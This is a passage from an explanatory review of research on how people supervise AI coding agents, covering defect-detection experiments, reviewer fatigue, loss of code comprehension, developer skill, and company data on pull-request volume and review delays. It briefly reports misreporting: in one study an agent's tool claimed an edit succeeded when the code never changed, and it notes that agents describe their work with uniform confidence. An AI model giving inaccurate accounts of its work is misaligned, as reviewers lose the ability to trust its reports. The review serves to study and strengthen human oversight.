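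Participants who resolved a defect went without typing for about 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed one. The successful participants may have spent more time reading or thinking, though waiting for the agent could also explain some of the difference. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished successful reviews from unsuccessful ones.

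### Better checks in the second round

Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%).

Participants did some extra checking in about 91% of cases in each round, but the checks themselves seem to have improved. The share of cases with diagnostic evidence rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which the participant recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. After adjusting for differences between tasks, only the increases in recognition and resolution were statistically significant. One participant was surprised to fail a task in the first round and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

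The feedback may have caused this improvement, but participants had also practiced the tasks, and the experiment had no group that continued without feedback. Reviewers at work usually learn about a missed defect only if it causes trouble later, and perhaps not even then. A team could show reviewers the defects later found in changes they had approved. That may not make them less confident, though, since average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 between rounds.

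Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful with the next piece of work. One of their interviewees had said that an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly restores attention, which fades after a single success, but they treat the result as preliminary because the 1 of 11 comes from six participants.

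There is another reason to doubt that extra attention simply faded. Participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the extra attention had faded, performance should have returned to around that level instead of falling to 9%. A success after a failure might make people less careful than they were at first, which would be an extreme form of automation complacency, but chance and differences between the participants are at least as likely explanations.

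### Whether checking wears people out

Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang published an experiment in 2026 on how tiring it is to work with AI coding assistants. The website CHI 2026 map, which covers that year's CHI conference on human-computer interaction, describes the design in its review *When Help Hurts*. Sixty participants did three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to using one model in three forms: suggestions inside the code, a chat, and structured prompts.

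With AI, participants reported a lower workload, finished faster and produced more correct code. But their stress and fatigue increased from task to task. Part of this increase was statistically associated with "verification load", a score the researchers calculated from failures, the time before the code first compiled, repeated rewriting, pauses and switches.

This score combines failures and rewriting, which suggest that something is going wrong, with long pauses in typing, which may be a sign of care. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, longer pauses accompanied successful reviews. A tool could therefore lower the score without improving anything, by encouraging people to check less.

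*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports a less favourable effect on workload. When participants had to understand existing code, AI assistance increased their workload regardless of the code's length or their experience. The results may conflict because the tasks differed. An AI that writes code saves the developer the work of writing it, whereas an AI that explains code gives the developer an explanation to check as well as the code. Reviewing an agent's finished change is closer to the second case.

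None of these results shows that fatigue makes reviewers miss more defects. Participants in the silent-defect experiment did better in the second half of the session, so any fatigue did not outweigh what they had learned. But they did only six short tasks, which is very different from spending weeks reviewing code they are responsible for. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interviewee who found AI-assisted work harder said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it." That responsibility may tire people, but it may also make them check more carefully.

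### Finding a fault in an agent's log

The code in these experiments was short, but reviewers may also have to find a problem in a long action log. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested this with 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates. Half read ordinary logs, and half used a viewer that showed each of the agent's steps and the resulting code changes.

Both groups first answered questions about what an agent had done, with median scores of 64% using the logs and 67% using the viewer. They then had 12 minutes to work out why each of two other runs had failed. The log group succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts and the viewer group in 6 of 10. In one of these runs, a tool reported that it had made an edit, but the edit never reached the code. The log contained the success message, while the viewer also let people see that the code had not changed.

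A person can therefore follow much of what an agent did without finding the fault. The study was small, though, and four participants were unfamiliar with language-model agents. The faults were also in the programs that ran the agents, not in code the agents had written, so the result applies more to diagnosing a failed run than to reviewing a finished change.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 participants answered multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real agent sessions. They got 76% right with ordinary logs, taking about 100 seconds per question, and 95% right with a diagram of the agent's steps, taking 44 seconds. Someone reviewing a whole session has more to read and has to work out what to ask, with no list of possible answers to choose from.

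None of these experiments tested how well people find defects in a large diff. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) examined whether an agent's log helps a reviewer find defects in the resulting code, but the reviewer was another AI agent.

### What short tasks with planted defects say about real work

These experiments made errors easier to find than they would be at work. Two thirds of the functions the agent delivered in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were faulty, and half of Kaufman and Murali's assertions were incorrect. A developer who has just approved 30 good changes has much less reason to suspect the next one. The functions were also short and came with a written list of requirements. A real request may leave out something important, as the shop owner's request left out parcels to Australia. Participants in the silent-defect experiment wore smart glasses that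 recorded what they looked at, which may have made them more careful than usual.

In other ways, the experiments made errors harder to find. Dissanayake and colleagues chose silent defects that passed the checks, and participants could not read those checks. A developer can normally open the test file and see, for example, that it has no test for refunds. She may also know the project well, have a colleague who reviews the change, and have a larger set of tests that catches the fault before anyone reviews it. Many participants had little professional experience, and detection improved with self-rated Python proficiency. The stakes were also low, and one participant said they would check more in serious work and that these tasks did not seem to need much effort.

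These differences could make the true detection rate higher or lower than 39%, and it probably varies greatly between projects. The reason reviewers missed many of the defects depends less on the laboratory setting. If no test includes a refund and nobody reads the refund code, an experienced developer will miss the defect just as a student would.

Results about effort may also change outside the laboratory. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) found that using GitHub Copilot through chat or code suggestions lowered the workload developers reported on assigned programming tasks. But when developers recorded 445 tasks from their real work, they rated the 120 that involved AI as more demanding than the rest. They may have used AI for their harder tasks, so the AI did not necessarily add to the effort.

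The number of defects that reach users depends on how often the agent makes them as well as how often reviewers catch them, so a team can't work it out from a detection rate alone, even an accurate one. If 5 in every 100 changes contain a silent defect and reviewers catch 39% of those, about three get through. If the agent makes only one such mistake in 100 changes, the same reviewers would let through fewer than one on average.

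## Whether supervising agents is a different skill from programming

Supervising a coding agent mostly uses skills that programmers already have, but in different proportions. In the silent-defect experiment, people who knew the programming language better caught more defects, while people with more experience of agents did no better than the rest. Delegating also leaves people knowing less about the resulting code. Researchers have measured this loss only over an hour or two, so it is unclear whether it builds up over years.

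The work has clearly changed. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2026) identified oversight as a new form of work, and is among the studies in which people spent more of their effort monitoring and debugging the agent as it took over the task. But new work doesn't always require a new skill. For example, an editor who used to be a reporter spends the day differently but still relies on knowing how to report a story.

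### Old skills, used more often

| Activity | Where programmers already did it | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Stating requirements | Specifications and instructions to colleagues | Every change needs a written request, and the agent fills the gaps by guessing |
| Splitting tasks | Project planning | Each piece has to suit what the agent can do and what a person can check |
| Reading unfamiliar code | Inherited projects and code review | Even a developer's own new project is full of code she has never read |
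| Designing tests | Everyday development | The tests matter more, and the agent may have written them |
| Judging evidence | Debugging | The agent's account of its work needs checking too |
| Dividing attention | Leading a team | Several pieces of work can come back within minutes |

The first four are familiar, though some programmers could once get by without being good at them. A programmer who writes the code herself can apply what she knows about a project without putting it into words, but she has to explain it to an agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) identifies this unwritten knowledge as the main barrier in Kumar and colleagues' observations, where agents were least effective without it. Experience seems to help. Feng and Yun (2026) found that experienced developers kept control by delegating in detail, while novices struggled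 between relying on the AI too much and cautiously avoiding it.

Judging evidence is partly a new skill for programmers. They have always investigated failures, but few used to compare a colleague's account of the work with a record of every command the colleague typed, which is closer to auditing. Supervisors also need to know things about the agent that have nothing to do with programming, such as what its permissions cover and which kinds of instruction it tends to ignore. This knowledge can go out of date when the model changes.

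Dividing attention among several agents is the part of supervision least like programming alone. Truell, writing on the website of the code editor company Cursor, describes developers who start several agents at once and spend their time breaking down problems, reviewing results and giving feedback. A team leader does something similar, but people on a team keep track of their own tasks and usually mention when they are stuck. In the experiments on catching errors, people reviewed one piece of work at a time, so the results can't show how well people supervise several agents at once.

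These demands do not make the work harder for everyone. In a company survey reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 31% of technical staff who used agents said agents had increased their cognitive load, and 51% said they had lowered it.

### How reviewing an agent differs from reviewing a colleague

Code review is the established skill closest to supervising agents, and someone who reviews colleagues' code well starts with an advantage. But some of the habits that make peer review manageable don't apply to agents' work.

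One difference is the volume of code to review. Writing code by hand usually takes longer than reading it, so one reviewer can keep up with several colleagues. Agents can produce code faster than people can review it, and Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner whose team had a backlog of pull requests for this reason.

A developer who has reviewed a colleague's code for a year may also know that he tests carefully but forgets about time zones. She knows where to look for mistakes, and he learns from her comments. An agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last one, so a correction lasts only if somebody writes it down and the agent follows it. In the healthcare project that Ferris and Bonilla studied, the agent reread a rulebook at the start of every session so that earlier lessons would carry over.

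A colleague who says "I wasn't sure about refunds" tells the reviewer what to test first, but an agent may explain everything fluently and with equal confidence. Tidy, well-commented code is also weaker evidence of care now that it takes little effort to produce.

An agent's corrections may also need more checking than a colleague's. When a colleague corrects one line, the reviewer can usually read that line and approve the change. A student in an experiment described below complained that the agent would "change somewhere unexpected or even destroy the original functions". Committing the code before asking for a correction saves some rereading, because the next diff shows only what the correction changed. The reviewer still has to rerun all the tests, since a small edit can break code elsewhere.

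Peer review also adds a second person's judgement to the author's. A developer who reviews her own agent's work may be the only person who has thought about it, and she is responsible for code she did not write. Dissanayake and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between authorship and responsibility. Teams therefore have a good reason to keep having a colleague review the change as well.

Some differences make an agent's work easier to review than a colleague's. The agent leaves a detailed log and will rewrite a change in smaller pieces when asked. The reviewer can criticise its work without causing offence, and can ask for far more tests than she could politely demand from a colleague.

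### Knowing Python helped, and knowing agents did not

If supervision were mainly a separate skill, people who often delegate work to agents should be better at it. Dissanayake and colleagues could check this because the 36 participants in their silent-defect experiment had rated their own Python ability and experience with AI agents.

| Self-rated Python proficiency | Participants | Silent defects resolved |
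|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The correlation between proficiency and success was 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was statistically significant (p = .041). Experience with agents was not significantly related to success (p > .48). Participants who often delegated multi-step tasks were no more thorough than the others.

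The groups are small. The top and bottom percentages correspond to about 8 of 14 cases and 2 of 12, so two or three different outcomes would noticeably change the gap between them. With 36 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6. The null result for agent experience is even weaker evidence, because a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more often than it would detect it.

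The experiment also tested only part of what supervisors do. It didn't test whether people could split up a large task or notice a dangerous command, and experience with agents might well help with those. But the result does suggest that using agents a lot doesn't by itself teach people to find a wrong comparison in ten lines of Python. Developers seldom hear about the silent defects they miss, so they can repeat the same inadequate check for months.

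Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. One said they had "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", so they accepted the code and ran the tests.

### Experienced developers accept more of the agent's code

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, used data from Cursor to study a much larger group of 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations. Schulz (2025) summarises the results for Cursor in *The productivity impact of coding agents*. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, adds details of the method.

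Developers with more years of work experience accepted the agent's edits more often. An additional 6.6 years of experience (one standard deviation) was associated with an acceptance rate about 6% higher relative to the average. For example, if the average developer accepted 50% of the agent's edits, someone with 6.6 more years of experience would accept 53%. With the older autocomplete feature, junior developers accepted more than senior developers did.

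Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to plan before asking for code, by 1.6 percentage points per standard deviation of experience, and users who planned first had more of their code accepted. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership concludes that the valuable skills are breaking down tasks, stating intent precisely and evaluating the result. Schulz more cautiously offers three possible explanations: experienced developers may be better at using agents, more confident in judging the code, or working on tasks that are easier to delegate.

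Acceptance rate is a poor measure of supervision, since a developer who accepts everything has a perfect rate. In the same study, designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. Designers are unlikely to be better than engineers at evaluating code, so something else must raise their rate, perhaps easier tasks or a lower standard. Such factors could also raise the rate of experienced developers.

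Sarkar also found that after Cursor made the agent its default mode, 24 organisations that already used the product merged 39% more pull requests per week, relative to the trend in 8 organisations that did not have it. (Dhanorkar and colleagues give the figure as 26%, citing the same research, possibly in a different version.) The share of merged changes that developers later reversed did not change significantly over the next six months, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. This is mildly reassuring about quality, but the same share of more merged changes still means more reversals in total, and reversals do not capture defects that nobody has noticed. The output figures also do not show which developers supervised well.

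Sarkar's results suggest that experience helps people delegate, and the silent-defect experiment suggests that it helps them check the work. These findings are compatible, and neither suggests that supervising agents is a skill people acquire separately from programming.

Anthropic's session data, as reported in the online guide *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), also seem to fit. The verified success rate was 15% for novices and 28–33% for everyone at intermediate level or above. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from basic competence and that mastery adds little. However, an automatic classifier assigned the expertise levels, and it may have labeled some users as novices because their sessions went badly.

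### What people know about code an agent wrote

If reviewing an agent's work depends on knowing how to program, it matters whether delegating to agents reduces that knowledge. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people understood a program they had just built with an agent.

The 54 participants were computer science students with an average of about five years' coding experience. They had up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variation on noughts and crosses, in which players make two moves per turn on a five-by-five board and win by filling a whole row or column. Half of the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files and showed each change as a diff to accept or reject. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and would give only general snippets of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

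The agent group finished faster, and their games met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code. While answering, they could see only the snippets of code included in the questions.

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
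| What is this snippet for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Averaged across the four types, the agent group scored about 67% and the chatbot group about 84%. Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so agent users could barely recognise their own program.

The last row matters most for supervision, because a reviewer can look up a function's name but has to be able to work out what a change will do. The groups were almost equal on this row. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. But agent users were much worse at saying what a piece of code was for, even with the code in front of them, and a reviewer needs to know that too.

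In both the chatbot group and the agent group, students who scored higher on a web programming quiz beforehand understood their code better. They also built better games in the chatbot group, but not in the agent group, because nearly everyone's game there was good. So a manager who sees only finished work may not be able to tell which developers could find a fault in it.

How the students reviewed the agent's edits may also have mattered. The seven who approved changes file by file averaged 77.7% on the questions, compared with 61.5% for the six who accepted changes by sending the next prompt. However, the file-by-file reviewers had also known more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Reading a diff carefully seems to provide some, but not all, of the understanding that comes from writing the code.

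The students judged their own understanding of the code fairly well. Their ratings rose with their scores, although part of this reflects the gap between the two groups. In the silent-defect experiment, however, people's confidence that their code was correct was little guide to whether it was. A reviewer may therefore learn more by asking herself "Could I explain how this works?" than "Am I confident that it's right?"

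### Changing the code later without the agent

For their last task, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone could use only the chatbot. If poor understanding is a serious handicap, the agent group should have struggled.

On average, the agent group scored an estimated 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues explain the small estimated difference as two effects that cancel out. The agent users started with better code, which raised their scores by about 18 points, but they understood it less well, which lowered them by about 20.

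This explanation is plausible but less secure than the comprehension scores, because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not how well people understood their code. A student who grasped the program quickly may also have been better at extending it, for reasons that a 12-question background quiz doesn't measure. The experiment showed neither a clear later advantage from the agent users' better start nor clear harm from their weaker understanding.

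The game was also tiny. Its main file averaged about 125 lines in the agent group, so a student could reread the whole thing before changing it, which a developer who has delegated 50,000 lines can't do. But students working for extra credit had little reason to learn how the code worked. One questioned the value of learning such things "when the AI can build it out for you". Someone who expected to maintain the code might have read it more carefully.

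### Learning something new with AI help

A randomised study by Anthropic tested whether people learn a new tool less well when AI helps them. Its 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They all wrote two features with Trio, but only one group could use an AI assistant, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library, which are much the same things a reviewer needs to know.

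Balepur and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI help harms the learning of new skills. Anthropic also found that the participants who showed stronger mastery had asked follow-up questions, requested explanations, or written the code themselves and used the AI for conceptual questions. More curious people may have learned more however they used the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking questions prevents the harm to learning.

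Asking an agent to explain its work may not help people understand it. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 63.5% on the comprehension questions, the lowest of four styles of prompting. The nine students who translated the requirements into technical instructions before giving them to the agent had the highest average, 74.3%. The students who asked for explanations may have done so because they were already lost. An explanation of finished code may also teach less than an answer to a question that comes up while writing it.

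### Whether the ability to review fades

Both experiments measured what people failed to learn, not whether they lost skills they already had. Junior developers may never acquire the knowledge that review requires. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) calls this missing knowledge incidental learning, which developers used to pick up informally by struggling with problems. Bainbridge's concern that skills fade without practice applies to senior developers.

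There is little evidence that skills fade. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared two modes of GitHub Copilot in an experiment with 24 developers who were getting to know an existing codebase. With the agent mode, they finished in 61.7% less time than with the mode that only answers questions, and reported a 57.4% lower workload. Their code was not significantly more correct. The records of their work showed a shift from active collaboration to passive supervision, which the researchers regard as a risk to skills, but they did not measure whether skills declined. Testing for that would mean following the same developers for months or years and regularly giving them code to review.

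Losing some programming skill may not matter. Developers who forget the exact syntax for sorting a list can look it up, and may be just as able to think of testing a refund. The results in the table weakly support this, since agent users did worst at recognising their own code and best at predicting the effect of a change. The loss would be more serious if people also stopped learning how programs typically go wrong, because a reviewer who has never dealt with a time-zone bug is less likely to look for one.

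People also use agents for work in areas they know little about. When *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* asked about the main value of agents, 31% of the 74 informative answers were about speed on usual tasks, and 30% were about work in unfamiliar code, subjects or technologies. One respondent was glad to "try things that I was scared to try". Such work may well widen people's experience, but it also means they are reviewing code in the areas where they are least equipped to find its faults.

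### Teaching people to review agents

The silent-defect experiment is the closest thing to a test of training, though it wasn't designed as one. Participants resolved more defects after seeing how their first solutions had turned out. Practice could explain that improvement as well as feedback could, and nobody checked whether it lasted.

Most other proposals draw on what successful developers already do. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership recommends training in planning, precise specification and critical evaluation, and suggests pairing junior developers with senior ones to work with agents. Feng and Yun also see mentoring as a way to pass on senior developers' judgement. These ideas are sensible, but teaching the habits of successful developers doesn't always make others successful. A beginner can, for example, learn to ask for a plan before any code and still miss what is wrong with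 it.

Balepur and colleagues suggest changing the agent instead. When someone has merely copied and pasted a request, the agent could ask them to review the code and restate the request in technical terms. The researchers have not tested this, and their participants liked the agent partly because it required so little effort ("I didn't have to think at all," one said).

A proper trial of review training would be fairly easy to run. Half of a group of developers could practise reviewing code with planted defects and then see what they had missed, while the other half reviewed the same code without that feedback. A month later, both halves would review new code with different kinds of defect. If the half that got feedback found more defects, that would be good evidence that people can learn reviewing as a separate skill. If only the developers who already programmed well improved, teaching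 programming would be a better use of the time.

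## How much time review takes: trials and company data

When companies adopt coding agents, their developers write more code and open more pull requests. Those pull requests tend to wait longer for approval, and the number of finished features and releases rises much less, if at all. How many hours people spend reviewing is less clear, because the large studies measure how long a change waits, not how long anyone spends reading it.

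### An early trial that measured people's time

In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on projects they already knew, doing some tasks with AI tools, mainly the Cursor editor, and others without. According to a news report reposted on SoylentNews, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

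*Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower* (2025) reports that developers using AI spent less time coding, testing and looking things up, but that prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and sitting idle took more time than this saved. They accepted less than 44% of the AI's code without changes, and review took 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and about 11 of those minutes were spent on review, so review alone can't explain the extra 19 minutes.

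These proportions are now mostly out of date, because newer agents work alone for longer, need less prompting and leave more to review. But the developers misjudged their own speed by nearly 40 percentage points, which is still a reason to treat surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them as weak evidence.

METR (2026) later tried to estimate time savings from transcripts of one month of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. This method takes much less work than a trial but can't replace one, and METR warns that it probably overstates the benefit. The transcripts leave out tasks that people did without AI, and staff who specialise in a task would have done it faster than the engineer assumed in the estimates. METR had also checked the model's estimates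 against only 34 known completion times.

### More code, but no clear rise in finished software

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard University, studied far more people in less detail. Their 2026 paper uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The data cover 300 million work events, such as commits and pull requests, from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026.

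According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the researchers combined direct measurements of AI use with GitHub activity to establish when each company adopted AI, and distinguished code-completion assistants from agents. In earlier work, Chen and Stratton had dated adoption from when a company began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor.

They then used difference-in-differences. Suppose pull requests rise by 30% at companies that have just adopted agents, and by 7% over the same months at companies that haven't. They would attribute the difference, 23 percentage points, to the agents. This is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without agents, which may not be true if companies adopt agents just as they start to expand, for example. By the end of the study, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, so few were left to compare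 with.

UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives the main results, and TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* adds the number of days.

| Measure | Change after a company adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Rate of completing tasks and features | No statistically significant change |
| Average time from opening a pull request to merging it | +49% (from 7.03 to 10.48 days) |
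| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |

(TechRadar's opening summary gives 49% for comments, but its own text and the other reports give 35%.)

The fourth row matters most. Chen and Stratton counted completed work in systems such as Jira, where companies list the tasks and larger features they plan to build. They found no statistically significant increase in the number of items completed. The items' size and complexity didn't change either, so companies weren't putting more into each feature. But the study doesn't rule out a modest increase from using agents.

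An average of seven days probably reflects some pull requests that stay open for weeks, and nobody is reading them for most of that time. Judging by the other figures, the work of reviewing seems to have increased less. If the companies' workforces stayed the same size, 23% more pull requests shared among 14% more reviewers is only about 8% more per reviewer. Each pull request may have needed more attention, though, given how many went back for changes.

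The rise in comments may also overstate how much more effort people put into review. By March 2026, AI tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% increase includes AI comments, people's comments per pull request may have risen by only 3% or 4%.

An earlier version of the study, with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, also found no significant increase in features shipped. But Jellyfish, which has a commercial interest in the subject, wrote at the time that pull requests were moving faster in its own data, which the later version contradicts. Agents may have slowed review in a way that the older assistants did not, or the difference may come from the choice of companies and dates.

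### When output doubles and reviewing capacity does not

More code can lead to longer waits and little extra software. For example, a team might open 20 pull requests a week and have reviewers with time for 25. If the team adopts agents and opens 40 a week, its reviewers still have time for only 25.

| After | Opened in total | Reviewed in total | Still waiting | Wait for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
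| 1 week | 40 | 25 | 15 | 3 working days |
| 2 weeks | 80 | 50 | 30 | 6 working days |
| 4 weeks | 160 | 100 | 60 | 12 working days |
| 8 weeks | 320 | 200 | 120 | 24 working days |

The team writes twice as much code but merges only 25% more, so the review queue keeps growing. Suppose also that a quarter of the agents' pull requests need a second review after corrections. Each pull request then takes 1.25 reviews on average, so 25 reviews a week are enough to finish only 20 pull requests. That is the same number the team merged before, and the queue is now much longer.

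If a review takes half an hour, the reviewers have 12.5 hours a week for reviewing. They could review all 40 pull requests in that time by spending just under 19 minutes on each, or they could take another 7.5 hours from other work. The team could also merge 15 pull requests a week without human review, or open fewer.

Waits also grow before a team reaches its limit, because work arrives unevenly. A standard formula from queueing theory, for work that arrives at random and takes a varying amount of time, is:

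```
average time from opening to approval = 1 / (capacity - arrivals)
```

With a capacity of 25 a week and 20 arrivals, the average wait is 1/5 of a week, or one working day. If arrivals rise by 8%, to 21.6, the average wait becomes 1/3.4 of a week, or about a day and a half, which is 47% longer. This is close to Chen and Stratton's 49%, but the match depends on the numbers chosen here, and real review has other delays. Still, the formula shows that a small increase in each reviewer's load can make waits much longer when reviewers are already busy.

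### A company that doubled its pull requests

One company had to handle a much larger increase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized software business that paid for unlimited use of AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The business gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

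Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not account for all of it. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same that month, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

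The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold. This doubled the load on each reviewer, which the company handled mainly by reviewing less.

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

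The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without a comment. A reviewer can read a pull request carefully and still approve it without commenting, so this doesn't prove that reviewers had stopped paying attention. If the percentages and the growth figures cover the same periods, though, the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold.

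Waiting times followed the same pattern. He and colleagues tracked the time from first commit within which nine in ten merged pull requests were finished. It rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received a written comment from a person, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall figure improved because more changes were skipping this slower review. Using AI reviewers may not reduce the load on people either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty with the volume.

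Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of review.

### From commits to releases

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they started using AI tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Releases rose by only about 30%.

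IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that agents that work alongside the developer led to 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. The effect shrinks with each step towards the finished product. The researchers also found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that they are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. A textbook formula with this elasticity, which gives equal weight to AI's part of the work (A) and the human part (H), shows what a value of 0.25 implies:

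```
output = (0.5 × A^-3 + 0.5 × H^-3)^(-1/3)
```

If AI work (A) and human work (H) both start at 1, output is 1. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, raises output only to 1.24, and even unlimited AI work could not raise it above 1.26. With A at 2.8, a 20% increase in H raises output from 1.24 to 1.47. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, so these figures are not predictions for any real team, but they show why extra reviewing time may be worth more than another agent once code is plentiful.

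The human part includes deciding what to build, testing it and releasing it, so the study can't show how much of the bottleneck is review. Quartz (2026) points out two other limits. The data come from public projects and app marketplaces, not companies' internal software. Also, code written today may ship months later, so some of the missing releases may just be late.

Automated steps can hold up work as well. O'Reilly cites figures from CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically. Activity on the service rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years.

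### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

The three large studies count different things, so most of their results are compatible. A finished feature may take several pull requests, some of them corrections to earlier ones. At He and colleagues' company, developers who used AI heavily opened more than twice as many pull requests for new features, and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes. The researchers did not have the company's task list, so they could not tell how many features were finished, or whether the fixes repaired code that AI had just written. A company could double its pull requests while finishing few additional features, as Chen and Stratton found on average.

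The estimated increases in pull requests are also closer to each other than they first appear. The doubling includes the effects of everything that changed at the company, which was unusually well placed to benefit from AI. Two of He and colleagues' stricter estimates compare each developer only with people who had not yet adopted AI. These estimates are about 14% and 18%, though the evidence for both is statistically weak. Chen and Stratton's estimate is similar, at 23%. He and colleagues argue that the stricter estimates are too low because the benefit grows with use.

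The findings about review are harder to reconcile. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests, whereas He and colleagues found no extra review rounds for AI-written ones. One explanation is that Chen and Stratton compared companies before and after adoption, while He and colleagues compared pull requests within one company. If reviewers became stricter or slower with everybody's work, the change would appear only in Chen and Stratton's comparison. Another possible explanation is that most of the companies in Chen and Stratton's study kept human review and accepted the delay, while the one in He and colleagues' study cut back on review.

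Another contradiction comes from public projects, where *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that agents' pull requests merged slightly faster than people's. But a fast merge in a public project often involves no reviewer. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

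### Why merge and revert rates are weak measures of review

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality as human review declined. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly level, as did the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change). Sarkar's study of Cursor users also found no increase in reverts. These results are somewhat reassuring, but both measures could look good even if reviewers were missing many problems.

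The merge rate records the reviewers' own decisions, so it goes up if they approve everything. It also drifted down at this company, from 91% to 85%, which means the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%.

A revert happens only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. A developer who finds the delivery mistake on £50 orders, for example, will probably just correct the comparison. An increase in pull requests can also hide a problem. If a company goes from 20 reverts in 1,000 pull requests to 50 in 3,100, its revert rate falls from 2% to 1.6% although it has two and a half times as many failures.

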